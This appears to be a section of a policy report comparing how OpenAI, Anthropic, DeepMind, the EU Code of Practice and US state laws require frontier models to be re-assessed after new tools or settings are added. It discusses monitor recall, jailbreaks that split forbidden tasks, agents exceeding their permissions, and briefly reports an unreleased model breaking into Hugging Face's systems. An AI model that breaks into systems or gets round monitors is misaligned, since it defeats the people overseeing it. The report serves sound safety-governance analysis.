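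In principle, this standard suits agents better than one based on a multiple of computing power. A new connector changes a product surface, so it could weaken the argument on the day it launches, even if the model hasn't changed. But the company making the argument also has to notice that it has weakened. Anthropic suggests that a developer could cover a broad category of models with one analysis instead of writing a new one for each release. That saves work, but makes it easier to assume that the old analysis covers a new tool.

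Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework began in May 2024 with a schedule much like Anthropic's. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. By September 2025, its rule was to assess a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Under this rule, a browser or a laboratory robot might count as a new capability, and a much larger reasoning budget as an increase in performance. Looser refusals for vetted users would probably count as neither. Since the rule refers to versions of a model, it is unclear whether the same model in a new scaffold counts as a new version.

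### Four changes under the rules

To see how the rules differ, suppose a developer has a model with High capability in biology, or Anthropic's equivalent, and plans to change one part of its configuration without retraining it.

| Change | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a browser | Assess again if the old reports no longer reasonably apply | Only if scores rise enough, six months have passed or the officer asks | No later than the next Risk Report |
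| Multiply the reasoning budget by ten | Capability tests should already cover the highest setting on offer | Same as for a browser | No later than the next Risk Report |
| Connect a laboratory robot | Probably assess again, because Critical includes connected equipment | Same as for a browser | No later than the next Risk Report; the case for safety may need to change at once |
| Loosen refusals for vetted users | Capability unchanged, but the case for the safeguards changes | No trigger from the change itself | Policy allows trusted users exemptions from the classifiers |

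#### A browser

Under OpenAI's rule, whether a model needs re-testing after it gains a browser depends on what the earlier reports covered. If testers had already given the model a browser, the capability results may still apply. If they hadn't, OpenAI has to judge whether a browser is significant, and its published results would not help much. Browsing changed deep research's score by only one to four points on four biology tests, but those tests may not have measured the help a novice most needs.

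The case for re-testing is clearer for the safeguards, because a browser brings web pages into the conversation, and an old Safeguards Report may contain no evidence that the monitors can handle them. OpenAI could therefore reasonably skip the capability tests for a new browser but still need to re-test the monitors.

#### A larger reasoning budget

OpenAI's instruction to test at the highest settings should cover reasoning budgets, although its four examples don't mention them. If the company sells a setting that uses ten times as much computing per question as the one it tested, the old results no longer show the full capability available to customers. On this reading, a "pro" setting needs its own capability tests unless OpenAI has already tested something at least as powerful. Such tests are expensive, which may be why OpenAI has sometimes relied on results from the standard setting.

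Anthropic's 2025 rule assessed a larger reasoning budget by how much it improved test results, so a tenfold budget was not the same as a tenfold increase in effective computing power. Suppose a biology score usually rises from 50% to 58% when a developer trains a model with four times the computing power. A larger reasoning budget would then require a full assessment if it raised the score to 59%, but not if it raised it to 57%. On a short test, one or two questions could determine whether a full assessment was required.

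#### A laboratory robot

OpenAI's definition of Critical capability includes a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment" to complete the production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. Taken literally, "can be" means that a model's level depends on what it could do if someone connected it. On this reading, OpenAI should assess this ability before anyone connects the model to a robot. The connection would change how easily someone could use the ability and how much OpenAI's safeguards had to prevent, but it would not change the model's level.

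If OpenAI waited to test a model until it was connected to a real laboratory, it might discover that it had been developing a Critical model for months without the safeguards that its framework requires during development. It is therefore sensible to start with a simulated laboratory, even though a simulation may leave out practical problems that would stop a real attempt.

OpenAI's scope rule covers new or updated deployments, which leaves a gap when customers connect tools themselves. If a company linked its own robot to a model through OpenAI's programming interface, and OpenAI released nothing new, the rule would not clearly require a test. OpenAI could still learn of the connection through its monitoring, or prohibit it in the terms for vetted customers, but those measures are separate from the decision to re-test.

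Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons concerns scarce expertise, but a robot supplies labour more than expertise. The robot might matter more for known weapons, where a novice's lack of practical skill is one of the main obstacles. Anthropic already applies its ASL-3 protections to models that could help with those weapons, so adding the robot would probably not change the label. The company would instead have to show that its classifiers could detect danger in a series of machine instructions as well as in ordinary text.

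#### Looser refusals for vetted users

Changing which users a model refuses does not change what the model can do. A developer that properly tested a helpful-only version already knows what capabilities vetted customers will get, so another capability test should add little. OpenAI still ran one for the version of Astra that it offers to approved life-sciences organisations.

The developer needs new evidence that the customers are trustworthy. OpenAI's framework calls this protection "trust-based access" and lists measures such as checking identities and preventing banned users from opening new accounts. The only test it lists for whether customers are trustworthy is to widen access gradually and watch carefully for abuse. This gives weak evidence when the possible harm is severe, because the developer learns that its vetting has failed only after the wrong person has had access.

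### What a fixed set of tests would contain

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commits to a fixed set of regression tests. OpenAI requires its scalable evaluations for every covered model before deployment, but it chooses those tests and can retire them. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it could not give highly specific details in advance about the tests it would use to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

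OpenAI's security rules come closest to a general requirement. For High models, the company says it will authorise, document, test and approve every modification to its systems, applications and infrastructure before deployment, and keep a way to undo the change. A new browser tool would presumably count as a modification. But the rules are meant to protect OpenAI's systems, so a tool could pass this check without anyone asking whether it helped the model with biology.

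The framework's appendix lists ways to measure how well each kind of safeguard works. OpenAI presents them as illustrations. Together with its rules for capability testing, they are specific enough to suggest a minimal set:

| Test to repeat | Basis in OpenAI's framework | What a change of tools might do |
|---|---|---|
| Biology tests on a version that rarely refuses, at the highest settings | Rules for measuring capability | Raise the model's capability |
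| Known jailbreaks, with some new expert attacks | Evidence that refusals are robust | Let a dangerous task through in small steps |
| Recall and precision of each monitor | Evidence that monitoring works | Create inputs or outputs that the monitor misreads |
| Attempts to open accounts without detection | Evidence that OpenAI can catch and ban users | Make a stolen or false account more useful |
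| Attempts by the agent to exceed its permissions | Evidence about the system's architecture | Give the agent a new way to act |

The last test comes from a part of the framework about models that cause harm on their own initiative. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it has no way to act. That argument may be sound for a chatbot, but a new tool can quickly invalidate it by giving the model a way to act.

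The developer should run the capability tests with the new tool on and off, keeping everything else the same. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI called re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model flawed and replaced it with measuring each safeguard directly. The monitor test also needs many harmless biology examples, or the developer could improve recall by blocking more legitimate work without noticing.

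Only adding the robot clearly requires the whole set of tests. A developer that loosens refusals for vetted users mainly needs to run the account tests and try new attacks on the remaining refusals. One that gives the model a larger reasoning budget mainly needs to run the capability tests, though a model that plans further ahead may also find better ways to split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts.

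The tests must also be large enough to detect a decline. Suppose a monitor catches 84% of dangerous conversations, and the developer wants an 80% chance of noticing if a change reduces that to 79%. With a new set of conversations each time, it would need about 940 dangerous ones in each test. If it re-ran the same conversations, about 280 would be enough, assuming the change made the monitor miss 7% of the set that it used to catch and catch 2% that it used to miss. But if the developer keeps repairing the monitor on the same conversations, the monitor will eventually do well on them because it has memorized them, so the developer should replace some of the set each time.

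Most of the re-testing can run automatically once the developer has written the tests. Expert attacks take people and time, so a few days of them may be all that is reasonable for a minor tool. The first comparison will be the hardest, because the developer needs a record of exactly which tools, instructions and settings produced the old results.

### How much the developer decides

In a 2025 analysis of OpenAI's framework, Coggins and colleagues argued that it does not guarantee any practice for mitigating risk. The framework's wording largely supports them. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently" minimised the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient. It describes the listed safeguards as examples, and its chief executive can accept any remaining risk. The framework sets no minimum refusal rate or minimum recall for monitors, and it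 does not guarantee outside testing.

The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions constrain OpenAI, but it would again be the judge of the most important one, whether the overall risk meaningfully increases.

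Coggins and colleagues' conclusion is a little too sweeping about security. OpenAI says it "will require" a list of security practices for High models, including multi-factor authentication, logged access and continuous monitoring by on-call staff. These are specific commitments, even if no outsider can enforce them. OpenAI gives no equivalent list for safeguards against misuse, which matter more when the concern is a novice using an agent.

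When the framework appeared, AI Lab Watch thought the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* had already criticised earlier OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks as underspecified and not conservative enough. It still described them as better than nothing and worth encouraging, provided nobody treated a company's promise as a substitute for public policy.

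Discretion is a bigger problem for re-testing than for the first test of a new model, because decisions not to re-test may be the ones that most need checking and leave the least evidence. When OpenAI assesses a major model, it produces a Capabilities Report and normally publishes a system card, which outsiders can criticise. If it decides that a new connector isn't significant, it may produce no report and have nothing to publish. Employees can ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but this doesn't help much if nobody ran a test or asked the group.

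There is still a good case for discretion. Developers change their products constantly, and a rule requiring a full biology assessment for every new tool would apply even to calculators and calendar connectors. Staff would probably come to treat the assessments as a formality. A fixed list of dangerous tools would be too narrow, because someone would soon invent one that wasn't on it. A list written in 2023 might well have included web search but omitted a scaffold that lets dozens of agents divide up a task.

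Fixed tests also become outdated. A company required to keep using the biology tests of early 2025 would now be running several that almost every leading model passes, leaving less time for harder ones.

Anthropic accepts the need for flexibility but thinks its main weakness is that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must present an argument for safety and whether that argument is adequate. Until that happens, it proposes that auditors or standards bodies review the arguments voluntarily. The 2026 policy requires outside review of Risk Reports in some circumstances, though Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet require it.

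A developer could make its re-testing decisions public and still keep most of its discretion. For each new tool given to a model designated High, it could publish a paragraph on what had changed, which earlier results it was relying on, which tests it had repeated and who had approved the decision. The paragraph would take little work for a calendar connector, but would be much harder to write for a laboratory robot if the developer hadn't done the tests.

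### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it would develop its Preparedness Framework further, to bring together safeguards for training and deployment and to reflect what future models could do and where they would operate. It considered this urgent because Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that most of the existing framework dated from 2023.

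OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September under the old version of its framework, and does not appear to have published the new version by early December. In April 2025, the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, though it did not promise to. The old version said little about how to safeguard a Critical model, and the update was supposed to supply the detail.

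OpenAI also continues to keep its Preparedness Framework separate from its legal compliance. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers some of its legal duties, says the company will keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

Some of the likely changes have appeared elsewhere. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The long-term aim is a safety case, a structured argument based on evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices and did not present the guidelines as finished rules.

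Since August, OpenAI has also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools in its research programme, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the rule covers every tool, nobody has to decide whether a particular one is significant. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, so it accepted substantial extra computing for a rule that leaves less room for mistakes.

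OpenAI's November document on managing risk similarly treats a model's move from isolated research to everyday use by staff as a large change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before that move, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily staff can monitor it. It also installs the classifiers that protect its public products against biological and cyber misuse. Before publicly releasing its most advanced models, it checks their robustness again with an automated attack system.

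Under these rules, new access is a reason to test a model even if its weights haven't changed. They apply when a model moves from research to staff use, or from staff use to the public. For a product already on sale, OpenAI still has to decide whether a new tool is a "significant new feature" under the April 2025 wording.

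## Laws that require a changed model to be assessed again

In the European Union, a company has less freedom to decide that a new tool doesn't matter. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers can meet those duties, and lists additional tools among the changes that can require a new assessment. Laws in California, New York and Illinois also cover changed models, but let developers decide how much change requires a new assessment.

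### The legal force of the Code

The AI Act is binding, but companies can choose whether to sign the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the Code, while others have to show it in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. In July, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Meta had not signed.

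The Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act, because following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. The largest fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

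The office also oversees AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* points out. OpenAI therefore couldn't exempt an agent from the office's oversight by arguing that the browser is part of the product and not the model.

### When the Code calls for a new assessment

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it has to identify the serious risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and add protections if they are not. Every signatory must include chemical and biological weapons among the risks it examines. In a Model Report, the signatory tells the AI Office why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that argument.

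The Code treats "versions with access to different tools" as versions of the same model, so adding a browser doesn't create a new model. The company must still update its report, and go through the full assessment process again, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument has been "materially undermined".

One example of such grounds is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances. Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, such as use a tool or control a machine. The Code lists three possible causes of such a change: "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". More inference compute means a larger reasoning budget. Another example is a material change in the model's use or its "integrations into AI systems".

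Companies still have to judge which changes are material, and a new calendar connector probably isn't. The Code makes them ask whether their argument for safety still holds, which is a better question than whether the model has reached the next risk level. So if a tool made a High model so much more dangerous that the old safeguards were no longer enough, the Code would require a new assessment even if the model stayed below Critical, while OpenAI's voluntary framework might not.

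A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment and the updated report before offering the change to customers. If the reassessment has another cause, such as an incident, the company has a "reasonable amount of time". The Code suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a company adding a terminal might have to wait a month before releasing it. The company doesn't have to repeat parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

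Companies must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update for a model if its capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk they have identified.

A good first assessment can reduce the need for later ones. Signatories have to test a model with the scaffolds and tools they expect it to have, including those in products they are only considering. If a company tests a model in January and plans to give it a browser in March, the January tests should include a browser. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for weak testing and for capability gains after the assessment.

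#### Lighter-touch evaluations

Between full assessments, signatories run smaller tests, which may be automated and don't have to meet the Code's full standards for model evaluations. Each signatory chooses when to run them, for instance after a set period or when it changes the model's reasoning budget or affordances, and must justify those trigger points in its safety framework. If the results are worrying, the signatory tests more widely or starts a full assessment.

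When a model gets a new browser, a company could quickly re-run its stored biology questions with the browser on and off. But the results for deep research and ChatGPT agent suggest that these questions can miss a benefit that appears when the answer depends on a thorough literature search.

#### When a model counts as similarly safe

A company can avoid some duties by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To do so, it must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also know of no other difference between the models, including in their affordances, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

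The status removes the need for outside evaluators, the six-monthly update and a public summary of the report, but the company must still reassess the model after a deliberate change that undermines its argument.

Small benchmark gains like those of deep research might satisfy the condition on scores. The condition on affordances would be harder to meet, because the company would have to explain why two new affordances, a browser and a terminal, don't matter.

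The earlier model must also qualify as a "safe reference model". It must either have completed a full assessment under the Code or have gone on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. Claude Opus 4 meets the second condition. Anthropic never settled whether the model had crossed the danger threshold, but it could still serve as a reference if Anthropic knew enough about it and had no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. "Safe" refers to the risk that remains after safeguards, so a potentially dangerous model can still be a safe reference.

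### How OpenAI applies the Code

The Frontier Governance Framework is OpenAI's public summary of how it follows the Code, and also the framework that California law requires. It presents precautionary designation as a safety margin. OpenAI writes that "out of an abundance of caution" it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The Frontier Governance Framework is clearer on this point than the Preparedness Framework.

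For models covered by the EU Act, OpenAI says it will update the Model Report after a new risk assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks no longer holds. Its wording differs from the Code's in several places:

| | The Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of changes to the model | More training, more tools, more inference compute | More training |
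| Integrations | Any material change | Those into OpenAI's own systems that "materially increase risk" |
| Six-monthly review | Send an updated report unless an exception applies | Decide whether an update is needed |
| Exception for an unchanged model | No change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | No material change in capabilities |
| Lighter-touch evaluations | Required at appropriate trigger points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |

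OpenAI's other two exceptions match the Code's, but the first is worded differently, which could matter for an agent. If OpenAI added a terminal and decided that the model's capabilities had not materially changed, its own framework would let it skip the six-monthly update. The Code would not allow this, because the terminal had changed the model's affordances.

OpenAI gives two possible triggers for its lighter checks: releasing an updated model and having reason to believe that a model's risk may have materially changed. The second is a little circular, since the checks are partly meant to find out whether the risk has changed. A trigger such as "whenever we add a tool that can run code" would be easier to follow.

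These differences don't prove that OpenAI breaks the Code. The company published a summary, and the full version it gives the AI Office may be more precise. The Code's stricter wording still applies to OpenAI as a signatory.

### California's "substantially modified" models

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one.

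The law doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework that describes how they decide whether a change is large enough to qualify. OpenAI's framework gives no explicit test for this. Its closest equivalent is its rules on updating Model Reports, which apply only to models covered by the EU Act.

Every developer's report must include the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, and the developer's website and contact details. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. They can put this information in a system card, so an appendix like the one OpenAI wrote for dots could be enough if it contained the required summaries.

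The law requires developers to report assessments but doesn't specify which tests to run. If a developer's framework doesn't require new biology tests after a change of tools, the developer's report could be accurate and still contain no new results.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from sources other than AI models. As with OpenAI's 2021 baseline, an agent that only fetches public pages would add little risk, but one that combines those pages into expert-level help with a weapon could still fall under the definition.

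California makes voluntary promises easier to enforce. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the attorney general can sue. Because OpenAI uses one document for both California and the EU, the attorney general might argue that breaking the document's European update rule also violates California law. No court appears to have considered this argument. The penalty also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to break.

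### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same words, "substantially modified", and also leave the definition to the developer's framework. They differ more in their dates and in how outsiders can check the developer's decisions:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 (current version) | 6 July 2026 |
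| Report on a substantially modified model | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Probably from 1 January 2027 |
| Framework defining such a change | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | None required | None required | Every year from 2028 |

AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* gives the date of New York's current version. That version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to describe their procedures "in detail" and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can issue rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could issue a rule explaining when a new tool counts as a substantial modification, so New York can clarify this more easily than California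 can.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives no separate starting date for transparency reports. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says most of the act takes effect at the start of 2027. If this includes the reports, developers will have to report substantial modifications a year before Illinois requires them to explain what the phrase means. Large developers will presumably use their California frameworks in the meantime.

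From 2028, independent auditors in Illinois will check whether large developers comply with the act, including the duty to follow their own frameworks. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own test for a substantial modification, but the act doesn't require auditors to decide whether the test was strict enough.

### One model, a browser and a terminal

Suppose a large developer has sold a model as a chatbot and now gives it a browser and a terminal, without changing the weights.

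In the EU, a company that signed the Code clearly has to do a new assessment if it originally assessed the model only as a chatbot. The tools turn the model into an agent, which is a material change in its affordances, and the company would have to finish the assessment before launch. If the original tests already included a similar browser and terminal, the old argument may still hold, and a new full assessment is only arguably required.

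In the EU, a company that did not sign the Code arguably has to assess a changed model again. The Act still obliges the company to address the risk of biological weapons, but the explicit example of additional tools appears in the Code. The AI Office could ask how the company knew that its old assessment still applied.

California's law arguably requires a new report, but it doesn't clearly require a new assessment. The agent has new uses and can do things that the chatbot couldn't, which supports calling it substantially modified. But the law defines a frontier model by its training and mentions combining a model "with other software", which suggests that the browser is separate from the model. The developer's framework would probably settle the question if it were clear enough.

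**New York:** The answer will be the same as in California from January 2027, unless the new office issues a more specific rule.

The answer will be the same in Illinois, probably from January 2027. From 2028, an auditor could at least check whether the company had followed its own definition.

The result would change if a customer added the tools. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. A start-up that connected the same browser to the model through a programming interface would not have to file a report, and the original developer might not either, because it had released nothing new. Under the Code, the original developer might have to update its Model Report once it learned that customers were using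 the model in a materially different way.

The EU's approach seems better suited to agents because it explicitly covers tools and requires assessment before launch. But it could delay harmless products if companies interpret "materially" too broadly. The state laws take up less of developers' time, but they give outsiders little help in challenging a decision that a tool was too minor to report.

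### Enforcement in 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

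Signatories that sell their own agents must monitor the model inside those products, so questions about monitoring could reveal how a company deals with new tools. But no question about a changed configuration appears in the published accounts.

In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Code lists a serious incident, or even a near miss, as a possible reason to update a Model Report, so a company may have to reassess a model after an incident even if it has changed neither the weights nor the tools.

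No regulator appears to have penalised a company for failing to reassess a changed model, or to have published guidance in 2026 on when a new tool makes a change "material" or "substantial". California's Department of Technology must review some of the state's definitions by 1 January 2027, but that review covers which models and developers the law applies to, not what counts as a substantial modification.
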